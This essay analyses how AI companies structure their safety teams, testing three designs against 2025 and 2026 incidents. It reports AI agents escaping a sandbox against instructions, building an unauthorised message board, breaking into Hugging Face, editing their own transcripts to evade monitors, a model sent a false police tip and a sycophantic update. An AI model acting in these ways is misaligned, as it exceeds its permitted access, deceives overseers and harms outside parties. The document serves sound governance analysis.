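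The most widely used version has one model judge another's answers against written principles, and developers train on those judgments. Delaney and colleagues noted in 2024 that this was already reasonably good at keeping chatbots from giving offensive replies. In a more ambitious proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, a person works with many copies of a trusted model to do better than the person could alone. Developers train a stronger model to imitate the whole group, then give the person copies of that model and repeat the process. Delaney and colleagues judged both this method and debate too undeveloped to help with the systems of the time.

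*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), from the evaluation group Apollo Research, says that AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents working inside AI companies. Developers often build these monitors from their own internal models.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that the monitor it now uses, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have caught the early signs and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The monitor was not running at the time. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a post on a personal blog, quotes this conclusion from OpenAI's report.

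This is a company's estimate of what would have happened, and agents may not leave an accurate record for a monitor to read. METR, which investigated the incident, found that the agents had researched ways to edit their own transcripts and had made small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. Even so, the biggest failure in OpenAI's account was in deployment, because nobody had switched the monitor on.

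Apollo's proposal treats deployment as a separate question. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to work inside a developer and test six claims about its monitoring. The first is that monitors cover every setting in which the company uses agents internally. Two others are that the monitors would detect an agent operating outside the company's control and that the company can trust the monitors. Apollo has announced a first pilot of such an evaluation with OpenAI. A scalable oversight team could be responsible for how well a monitor detects trouble, but it could not guarantee coverage unless it had authority over every group that runs agents.

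### What companies have published

Delaney and colleagues found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to the research area that fitted it best.

| Research area | What the work involves | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Better ways to train on people's judgments, including scalable oversight | 31 |
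| Mechanistic interpretability | Turning a model's internals into concepts people can understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Reliable behaviour on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Whether models seek power, and how to stop them | 3 |
| Honest AI | Models that report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | New kinds of system that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
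| Unlearning | Removing dangerous abilities from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Building misbehaving models to study | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limiting the harm a misaligned model could do | 0 |

Interpretability and human feedback, which includes scalable oversight, account for 50 of the 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues considered possible business reasons for such patterns, namely a company's reputation, regulators' demands and whether the research makes products more useful. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful, so companies had two reasons to pay for it.

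The count is a less reliable measure of how much work companies did. It leaves out unpublished research, and companies have good reason to keep some work on attacks secret. It also includes each paper only once, even if the paper covers two subjects.

It has also become outdated quickly. The companies had then published nothing on controlling untrusted AIs, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind now both name control as an area of work. Delaney and colleagues expected research on model organisms to progress slowly without outside support, but in 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their tool at Anthropic on a deliberately misaligned model. Delaney and colleagues made the same forecast for multi-agent safety, and it has held up better, since none of the teams that the six developers have named is devoted to that area.

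In December 2026, Anthropic's research page listed 50 posts from the Alignment team, 39 from the Frontier Red Team, 35 from Interpretability and 30 from Societal Impacts. These figures cannot be added to the 2024 count because they are for posts sorted by team, not papers sorted by subject. They suggest that interpretability is still one of the most visible parts of Anthropic's safety work.

### Funding a method

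A team with visible results is easier to fund. Interpretability researchers can show a manager a published paper or a working demonstration within months, whereas Superalignment asked for four years. Their work can also have commercial benefits. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that some industries avoid AI because nobody can see how it reaches its answers. The law requires mortgage lenders, for example, to explain their decisions, so they cannot use an opaque model. Understanding models better could open such markets, which gives a company a reason to pay for interpretability even if its leaders care little about catastrophic risk.

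Skilled researchers are scarce too. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that only 100 to 200 people work full-time on reverse-engineering networks. In late 2026 OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. A company that broke up its interpretability team might later have to spend a lot to rebuild it.

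But a method-based team depends more on its method than a risk team does. A misuse team whose classifier fails can look for another, since misuse is still a problem. When an interpretability team's main tool fails, managers may reasonably ask why the team exists, so its members have an incentive to defend the tool for too long. Google DeepMind's researchers instead published evidence against their own main project, and they could risk this because their skills were more valuable than the tool. Similarly, after Kantamneni and Engels reported in a paper that sparse autoencoders had little advantage, Kantamneni helped to lead Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders, and Engels co-authored Google DeepMind's pragmatic agenda.

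### "Detection is not prevention"

A team can become skilled at its research method without making anyone safer. For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven outside reviewers graded companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). No company scored above a C- on existential safety, the weakest area. The institute reports that reviewers questioned the industry's reliance on interpretability and on monitoring written reasoning because "detection is not prevention".

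The objection is right that these tools don't prevent harm on their own. If a probe recognizes a request for malware, somebody still has to connect the probe to software that blocks the answer. If an audit reveals that a model suspects it is being tested, somebody has to decide whether to trust the test and whether to delay the release. Google DeepMind's researchers warned that training a model until the tools stop detecting a problem may only teach it to hide the problem. So prevention often depends on someone with the authority to stop the model, who rarely works on the interpretability team.

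Detection can help with prevention when a company arranges for someone to act on the results. Google's probes against misuse work this way, and so would a monitor that alerted OpenAI's security staff a day before a breach. Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team studies monitoring alongside the staff who protect deployed models, so an alarm can lead quickly to a response. Interpretability researchers can also trace a fault to its cause, which the staff who train models can then correct.

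The Hugging Face incident suggests how easily a company can leave a method out. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report and found no mention of interpretability in either. This is weak evidence, since staff may have done interpretability work that neither report describes. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not either. Interpretability tools might not have helped much anyway, since Google DeepMind's interpretability team had written in 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting as agents in complex settings. Still, OpenAI lists mechanistic interpretability among its safety work, and as far as OpenAI has described that team's role, the team was not responsible for explaining a break-in.

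The best reply to the reviewers is that broad methods can help protect a company against dangers that nobody has listed. A list of risks includes only those its authors foresaw, but a tool for reading a model's internals might reveal a problem that none of them had imagined. *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* defends a varied set of research projects on similar grounds. Anthropic wanted its work to be useful in a wide range of scenarios, from safety being easy to it being extremely difficult.

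Only some interpretability tools can help find dangers that nobody anticipated. A linear probe learns from labelled examples, so it can only find what somebody already knows to look for. Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders don't need labels, so an investigator can use them without deciding in advance what is wrong. Google DeepMind's experiment compared the two approaches on harmful requests, a known danger, which gave the probe a natural advantage. It did not measure how well autoencoders would reveal an unknown danger.

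Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to such a test. They had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents equipped with natural language autoencoders did better than those using other methods, and they could succeed without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment. That is encouraging, although the agents had been told to look for a fault. In ordinary work, someone has to spend time searching a model that seems to be behaving well, and a team that must show practical results within 18 months may find that time hard to justify.

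## Which problems have fallen between teams?

Since April 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of several failures, and we can test the three designs against these cases. The companies usually explain what their tests or monitors missed but rarely say which team should have caught the problem, so any link to team structure is an inference.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

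On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

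OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the cause to training. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which are scores for their answers. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

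The update did well in automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had some tests for deception and false statements, but used them more to track progress than to block a release. It had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and the Model Spec discouraged it. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

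The only warning came from experts who tried the model by hand, some of whom thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later said the launch was the wrong decision.

Researchers were therefore studying sycophancy, but nobody had a test for it that could stop a launch. It also fell outside the main focus of the safety tests because the users were not malicious. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat personality and reliability problems as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely.

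### Users in mental distress

A flattering chatbot is most dangerous to someone who is already unwell. OpenAI named mental health and emotional over-reliance among the safety concerns that the update raised. It already tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health, but a test of single answers could easily miss the different danger that comes from confiding in a chatbot every night for months.

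OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. The company had not made this use a primary focus, but said it would become a more meaningful part of its safety work.

Other companies have faced lawsuits over similar harm. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) cites suits alleging that Character.ai's chatbots encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with them. The suits also allege that the company designed the bots to be addictive.

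A misuse team has little reason to take on such cases, because the user is the victim and there is no attacker. A misalignment team might not take them on either, if the model was doing roughly what the user wanted. OpenAI's criteria for Tracked Categories would probably also exclude harm this gradual. Method-based teams could write tests and retrain the model, but they would need advice from clinicians, whom they have little other reason to hire.

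### Research before and after release

Strauss and colleagues asked whether AI companies study what happens once people use their products. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. With help from a language model, they classified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. Their sample includes work on products already in use, whereas Delaney and colleagues counted only technical work before deployment.

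The companies' safety research was increasingly about alignment and testing, mostly before release. Strauss and colleagues then searched all titles and abstracts for eight sensitive subjects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. They split credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so the counts below are adjusted totals.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
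|---|---|---|
| All eight subjects | 67 (4% of output) | 217 (6% of output) |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Behavioural risks, such as sycophancy and persuasion | 6 | 16 |
| Addiction and relationships with chatbots | 0 | 0 |

Even some of the six behavioural papers may not concern effects on users, because the search terms for that subject included reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

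Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. A company has the best records of how people use its chatbot, but studying how the chatbot harms them may produce evidence for a lawsuit. Their comparison with universities only partly supports this explanation, because academics, who have no chatbot to protect, devoted only a slightly larger share of their papers to these subjects. Academics may have had too little data, since companies seldom share usage records.

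A keyword search also misses papers that use different words, and this count, like the one by Delaney and colleagues, leaves out unpublished work. The count is still reasonable evidence that few people at the leading companies specialized in harm to distressed users in early 2025, just before the GPT-4o update.

The same study found that companies had also published very little on agent safety. Nearly all the failures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved agents, and most of them happened during testing or internal use. More research on released products would not necessarily have prevented them.

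### A model that kept trying

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model, designed to work by itself for very long periods, had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), when a limited number of staff used the model, it often looked for another way to finish the job after a restriction blocked it, whereas earlier models stopped and reported back.

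In one evaluation, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated computer environment meant to contain it, and then posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries cited it. In another case, the model worked around a security scanner while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions, and told the user what it was doing.

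OpenAI's existing tests suited shorter tasks and had not revealed this behaviour. Many of its controls also checked one action at a time, so a series of acceptable steps could lead to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the work and can interrupt it. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

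Teams divided by time horizon would have struggled to place this model. Employees were already using it, but it was too advanced for tests written for earlier models. The failures also combined a security problem, the weak sandbox, with an alignment problem, the model's willingness to search for the weakness. The case is still partly a success for monitoring, because OpenAI discovered the behaviour by restricting access to the model and watching what it did.

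### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI did not extend this protection to all its agents in time. By July 20, 2026, the long-running model had been back in use for several weeks with its new monitor. That month, other agents broke out of OpenAI's hacking tests and attacked Hugging Face while no monitor was reading their reasoning. OpenAI said in August that it had concentrated on internal use of frontier models and on their reinforcement learning (training with reward signals) because it considered those the riskiest. METR reported in October that some of OpenAI's training runs had also gone unmonitored.

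The company had several chances to notice the problem earlier. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives these dates:

- On May 12, an agent in training left a note on an internal software service, asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an unauthorized message board.
- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.
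- On June 27, a security alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On July 4, heavy activity by agents made the service unavailable. Responders found the next day that agents had taken administrator control of it, and they shut it down and closed the weaknesses they knew of.
- On July 7, the hacking tests resumed. Agents built a new message board the next day.
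- Between July 11 and July 13, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- On July 19, another security alert started the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents to the attack.

About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack, according to figures from the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research cited in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

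By the end of June, one internal team and a group of security responders had each seen the message board. But the leaders of the July 5 response did not know it existed or understand why communication between agents mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The missing information affected the decision to restart the tests. The study of the West German transport ministry described earlier found that information tends to get lost between divisions in this way.

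On July 5, the responders removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, which is sensible after an ordinary break-in. An alignment researcher might have asked why agents that were supposed to work separately were helping each other, and whether they would do it again. Even after the attack, OpenAI was slow to combine these two views. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" and only later as the work of models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

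Several other kinds of safety work contributed to the failure:

- Evaluations: the hacking test had 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.
- Model training: one training run had rewarded increasingly complex cheating, which may have made the main model more likely to cheat in the hacking tests.
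- Safeguards: the tests ran without the protections that customers' models have. OpenAI later found that its usual ChatGPT software and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in such a test.

Specialists in any one of these areas could have reduced the danger, but none could see all of it. OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. It has promised clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. The most serious alerts now go to the safety, security and research teams together. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI has not said outright that responsibility was unclear, but these changes imply it.

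### Claude on real websites

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth, which staff had missed in their first search, of about 141,000 transcripts. They found it while gathering records for METR, then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

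The same outside partner had built all four evaluations. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic blamed poor operational security as well as Claude's behaviour. Claude may have explained away signs that the systems were real, and it was willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

Anthropic had put a lot of effort into security before it discovered these incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide programme, begun in April, that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic says the programme missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

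In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported more unintended actions. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form and reached data that should have required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said these cases had minimal effects and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

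Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 came across a page about an unsolved homicide during a test that asked it to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model used a Philadelphia police form to submit a tip saying that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

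The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The department nevertheless called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

A team that protects customers would have had no reason to watch this test, because it involved no customers. The test's designers had tried to prevent some kinds of harm, but they overlooked one way the model could affect strangers. The earlier break-ins crossed another boundary, between Anthropic and the partner that built the evaluations. Reorganizing Anthropic's teams would not remove that boundary, so someone has to be responsible for checking partners' work. Anthropic has since asked outside testers to isolate their sandboxes, monitor the model continuously and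 state clearly what it may access.

### Who would have owned each failure?

The table gives the author's analysis of who would have been responsible under each design, because the companies rarely blame team structure in their disclosures. "Clear" means one team would have had the main duty to prevent or detect the failure. "Shared" means several teams would each have had part of that duty, and "none" means every team could reasonably have regarded the problem as somebody else's.

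| Failure | By time horizon | By type of risk | By method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Clear: team for current models | Clear: misalignment team, because training produced the flattery | Shared: model training and evaluations |
| Harm to users in mental distress | Clear: team for current models | None: no attacker, and often no obvious fault in the model | Shared: model training and evaluations, both without clinical expertise |
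| Long-running internal model | Shared: teams for current and future models | Clear: misalignment team | Shared: evaluations, agent monitoring and model training |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Shared: teams for current and future models | Shared: cybersecurity and misalignment teams | Shared: evaluations, agent monitoring and model training |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | Clear: team for current models | Shared: accidents (a gap in the instructions) and misalignment (an invented sighting) | Clear: evaluations team, which would run the test |

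Division by time horizon has the most "clear" ratings, but a clear owner may still overlook a particular problem, because a team for current models is responsible for almost everything that goes wrong today. OpenAI already had such a team, Safety Systems, when it released the flattering update.

Dividing teams by risk has the most varied results, which depend on how broadly a company defines each risk. A misalignment team that studied only catastrophes would have ignored the flattery. If a company created a team for users' wellbeing, that team would be responsible for the harm to people in distress. Dividing teams by method usually leaves responsibility shared, because preventing most of these failures required several skills.

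No design makes one team clearly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The table also omits the stage at which each failure occurred, which may matter more than any of the three principles. The long-running model, the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the model that sent the police tip were all being tested or used internally. Safeguards are often switched off at that stage, and the staff who protect customers may not be monitoring the models. OpenAI later began describing its defences by stage, from research to public release, which at least makes this gap easier to see.

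### Haste, weak tests and novelty

Team structure may be only a small part of the explanation. Anthropic was in a hurry, and by spring 2026 it was producing new training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, faster than it could check them. It stopped changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Human reviewers had also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. They were overworked, and reorganizing them would not have given them more time. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to the July incidents. OpenAI also moved quickly, restarting its hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service.

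Weak tests are a good explanation for the GPT-4o update. A single test for sycophancy might have stopped it, and OpenAI could have written that test under any of the three team designs. But staff had already discussed the risk, which suggests that the test was missing partly because nobody had the job of writing it. Team structure cannot explain the decision to release the update, because the expert testers' doubts reached the decision-makers, who chose to trust the users' reactions instead.

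Novelty matters most in the Hugging Face case. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers consider it the first real instance of AI escaping human control in the way researchers had long feared. OpenAI had tested its sandbox but did not know about the flaws that the agents found. A company can hardly make anyone responsible for a danger that nobody has imagined, which helps explain why OpenAI was unprepared in May. But by June 27 its own responders had identified the message board and connected it to a hacking test. After that, the problem was that the people who understood part of the danger were not deciding whether to continue.

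A single risk team might not have done better. TNW points out that warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten, while specialists who work beside engineers may act on them sooner.

The evidence about who knew what comes mainly from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the outside investigators spent a total of six days there and concentrated on the agents' behaviour. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents, and it has not said whether the team that saw the message board in May warned anyone. If the team told no one, a shared alert system might have been enough to prevent the attack. If the team did warn someone and nothing happened, it needed more authority or a manager with that authority.

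## Does it matter more whom safety teams report to?

How a company divides its safety teams determines which problems they look for, but who decides what to do about those problems depends on the reporting line. Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, the people in charge of the launch knew that expert testers had doubts, and they went ahead anyway. When the Superalignment team asked for more computing power, the vice president of research refused. Redrawing the boundaries between teams would probably not have changed either decision.

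Authority explains less about the other failures. The leaders who responded to the July 5 outage at OpenAI did not know about the agents' message board, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police. A safety team with the power to stop those tests could not have used that power without knowing what had happened. Reporting lines therefore matter most once somebody has noticed a problem, and poor boundaries between teams can prevent anyone from noticing.

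In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Google both changed whom some of their safety staff report to. OpenAI moved them closer to the researchers who build its models, and Google moved them further away.

### OpenAI puts safety under research

In July 2026 WIRED reported on a memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, already vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, told staff the same week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, is his interim replacement and reports to Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*.

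Chen's main reason was speed. He wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner, which increased the demands on safety staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* quotes him as wanting safety to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. If a company releases a model every few weeks, a team that starts work after training has almost no time to change anything.

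Critics cited in the same article argue that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less leverage to delay or block a product. Glaese is now responsible both for research and for the teams that might want to slow it down. She knows both kinds of work and can settle a dispute between them quickly. But two executives who disagreed would have had to take the dispute to someone more senior, whereas Glaese can decide it herself without anyone above her learning about it.

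According to The Next Web, this is the second time in less than two years that OpenAI has put its safety organization under a research leader. The company's history does not clearly favour either design. The chief scientist co-led Superalignment, but the team still could not get the computing power it wanted from the research department. Safety Systems had its own head when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update.

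A month after the reorganization, OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of the model's hacking ability. This is the best evidence so far that the company can restrain itself with its safety teams reporting to research. But its agents had just attacked Hugging Face, and outside pressure was strong. Even after the slowdown, Albergotti's column *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (2026) called for the company to go further. TNW noted in August that OpenAI had not said who made the decision, so outsiders could not tell whether the safety teams had pushed for it or senior executives had acted on their own.

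### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biology and for hacking. According to TNW's summary of the report, nobody appeared to have lost a job, and OpenAI called the change streamlining ahead of its stock market listing. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team, now works on the implications of AI that improves itself.

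OpenAI disputes the Financial Times report. A spokesperson told TNW on August 18, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain, "our head of safety". The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW published this reply.

The two accounts agree that different people lead the work on different subjects, but disagree about whether those people still form a team. The question is harder to answer because OpenAI had spread the work out once before. In April 2025 the newsletter Obsolete reported that the head of Preparedness had stepped down several weeks earlier, and a spokesperson told the newsletter that several teams now shared the work.

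| Date | Preparedness at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 | OpenAI sets up the team under Aleksander Madry |
| July 2024 | OpenAI moves Madry to research on AI reasoning, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela takes over |
| Spring 2025 | Candela moves to a team working on healthcare, and OpenAI says several teams share the preparedness work |
| February 2026 | OpenAI hires Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness |
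| July 2026 | OpenAI lists Preparedness in its survey answer; according to the Financial Times, it disbands the team at the end of the month |
| August 2026 | OpenAI denies disbanding the team |

After the 2025 change, there may not have been much of a Preparedness team, which could be another reason OpenAI left it out of its survey answer that December. If so, OpenAI probably rebuilt the team in some form when it hired Scandinaro, about five months before the events now in dispute.

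OpenAI's arrangement has probably changed who sees all the catastrophic risks together. Under Scandinaro, this was one manager's main job. Now the first person above all three subject leads is Jain, who as head of Safety Systems is also responsible for the guardrails on ordinary products. If an agent hacked its way out of a test to get more computing power for its own research, the leads for cybersecurity and self-improvement would each understand part of the danger, and Jain would have to put the parts together.

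Under OpenAI's framework, Preparedness supplied evidence, a committee made recommendations and the company's leadership decided whether a model had reached a critical threshold. TNW therefore overstated the team's power when it wrote that under the old structure "a named team owned that call". Scandinaro's team could have made a warning harder to ignore, but it could not have stopped Astra by itself.

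### Google moves a team out of DeepMind

Google made the opposite kind of change a few weeks later. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that in early September Google moved about 90 people from Google DeepMind's AI responsibility team to its global affairs organization, which runs the company's lobbying and public policy.

Erin Woo reported the plan in the Wall Street Journal after reviewing an internal email. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a summary of her article, says that the unit tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on their users. Among the designs considered earlier, only a team for current models would obviously have covered these psychological effects, so Google is unusual in having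 a named group that works on them.

Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* and DIGITIMES also describe fears that the team would be less able to detect threats in new models. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across all its models and products.

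The worry about access is easier to assess than the one about independence. Testers in another division will probably hear about a new model later, unless Google gives them a firm right to see it. Google used this argument itself in 2024, when Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that its Responsible AI teams were moving from Google Research to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Those teams may not be the same people who moved out in 2026, but the reasoning would apply to anyone who tests models.

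It is less clear whether the transfer made the testers more independent, because it may have replaced one conflict of interest with another. Inside DeepMind, they worked in the same organization as the people who wanted to release Gemini. Global affairs does not build Gemini, so in that respect its staff should find it easier to object. But lobbyists have their own reason to dislike a finding that a Google model could help someone make a nerve agent, since a legislator might quote it.

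Google has moved such staff between divisions before. Early in 2024, WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported that the company had split up its Responsible Innovation team of about 30 people after the team's founder, Jen Gennai, left her role. A Google spokesperson said that 90% of the staff had moved to trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services and is also part of global affairs. Sources said that nobody seemed to have been laid off. As at OpenAI, the restructuring coincided with a change of leader.

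The 2026 transfer also came during a wider upheaval. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced changes at Google DeepMind on August 5, and *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) described a division in trouble. Moving the responsibility team may therefore have had as much to do with reorganizing DeepMind as with any theory of how to make AI safe.

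Anthropic made a similar choice when it put its Frontier Red Team in the Anthropic Institute. At both companies, people who test for biological risks now work in units that deal with governments and the public. These units can get test results to regulators more easily, but somebody has to make sure the results also reach the people who train the models.

### The case for embedded teams

An embedded safety team works inside the research or product group it assesses. The best argument for this arrangement is that changes are easiest to make early. Suppose a model takes eight weeks to train and launches two weeks later. In week three, a safety researcher on the training team notices that a reward signal favours flattery, and a colleague adjusts it that afternoon. A reviewer from a separate department would first see the finished model in week nine, when fixing the same fault would mean retraining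 the model or delaying its launch. Either request would meet more resistance.

The GPT-4o update fits this example well, since OpenAI's staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy. If one of them had helped choose the reward signals, they might have asked what the signal based on users' ratings would do when combined with the others. The testers who had doubts about the update saw it only when it was nearly ready.

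Access is another advantage. Much of what safety staff need to know, such as which training run behaved oddly or which monitor keeps breaking, never reaches a formal report. People who attend a project's meetings and work in its code learn these things without asking. Google DeepMind's AGI safety researchers came to work closely with the Gemini teams partly because they wanted their methods to be used in real models.

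Embedded staff can also respond faster. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after its July 5 response, and a separate review board that met weekly might have missed the decision.

A company can give people access without making them report to the managers they assess. Under Apollo Research's proposal, for example, outside evaluators would see much of what a developer's employees see but would work for someone else. A developer could similarly give its own safety staff desks and accounts in the research group and a manager outside it.

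### The case for separate teams

Suppose that in week three of the eight-week example, the training team's manager refuses to change the reward signal. The embedded researcher can appeal to someone more senior, but that manager may decide her next project and promotion. She may reasonably choose to save her objections for something worse. Executives would then hear about fewer problems than their staff had found, even though no one had lied to them.

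A separate team has more standing to object because its members' careers do not depend on a launch. Its manager can take a disagreement directly to the chief executive or the board. Outsiders can also hold such a team responsible more easily, because they know whom to ask about a missed warning.

A separate team can also look across projects. Hacking experts in two product groups may each see one strange transcript and think little of it, while someone who reads both might recognize a pattern. An anonymous former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. This is one person's experience, but it describes the problem that a central team should solve.

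An executive can ignore a separate safety team as easily as an embedded one, and perhaps more easily, because the separate team is not present when decisions are made. If its staff have fallen behind on how the newest models work, researchers may also have good technical reasons to dismiss their advice. Safety staff need both technical knowledge, which comes mainly from embedding, and standing within the company, which comes mainly from separation. A company that relies on one design has to provide what it lacks in some other way.

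### Three lines of defence

Banks and other industries have tried to get both by giving the two jobs to different people. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett explains how AI companies could adopt their model. It assigns every risk-related role to one of three lines:

| Line | Job | Closest match at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First | Build and release products, and manage their risks from day to day | Research and product teams |
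| Second | Give the first line expert advice, monitor its work and challenge its decisions | Safety Systems and Preparedness |
| Third | Check that the first two lines are working, and report to the board independently of management | None among the safety teams OpenAI has described |

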